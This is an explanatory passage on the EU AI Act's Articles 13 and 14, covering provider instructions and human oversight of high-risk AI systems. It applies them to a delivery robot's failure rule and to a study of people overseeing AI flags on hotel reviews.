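Articles 13 and 14 of the European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, set rules on the information that overseers receive and their ability to act on it. These rules apply to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. As adopted in 2024, this class covers a list of uses, such as hiring and policing, and AI safety components in certain products that need an outside safety assessment. A delivery robot could fall into the second group, depending on its design and on product-safety law. Cars and aircraft have their own approval laws, so the two articles do not apply to them directly.

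Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". The instructions must describe any known or foreseeable circumstances in which the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, whether it is used as intended or misused in a reasonably foreseeable way. They must also state how accurate the system is, what could affect its accuracy and, where appropriate, how it performs for specific groups of people.

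Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, and to notice when it behaves unexpectedly. They must be able to override or stop it. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

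The Act originally set starting dates of 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and 2 August 2027 for regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Companies should check the current consolidated text before relying on any of these dates.

A failure rule could supply part of what Article 13 requires. "The robot often tips over with more than 15 kg on slopes above 8 degrees" describes a known circumstance that may endanger people, and an operator can remember it. But instructions have to be complete as well as concise. If the engineers know that 120 of 200 failures happened on trips outside the rule, they could hardly leave this out. They would also have to describe what they know about those failures and report how often trips outside the rule fail. They would need to consider foreseeable dangers that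 never occurred in the tests too, such as wet leaves if the tests were run in summer. Neither article mentions decision trees or sets a minimum fidelity.

Article 14 is harder to satisfy with a rule alone. A rule may help an operator understand the robot's limitations, but the operator also needs a working way to stop the robot, and enough time and skill to do better than it would. The people who judged hotel reviews saw correct warnings and could always override the AI, yet they were not significantly more accurate on the flagged reviews.
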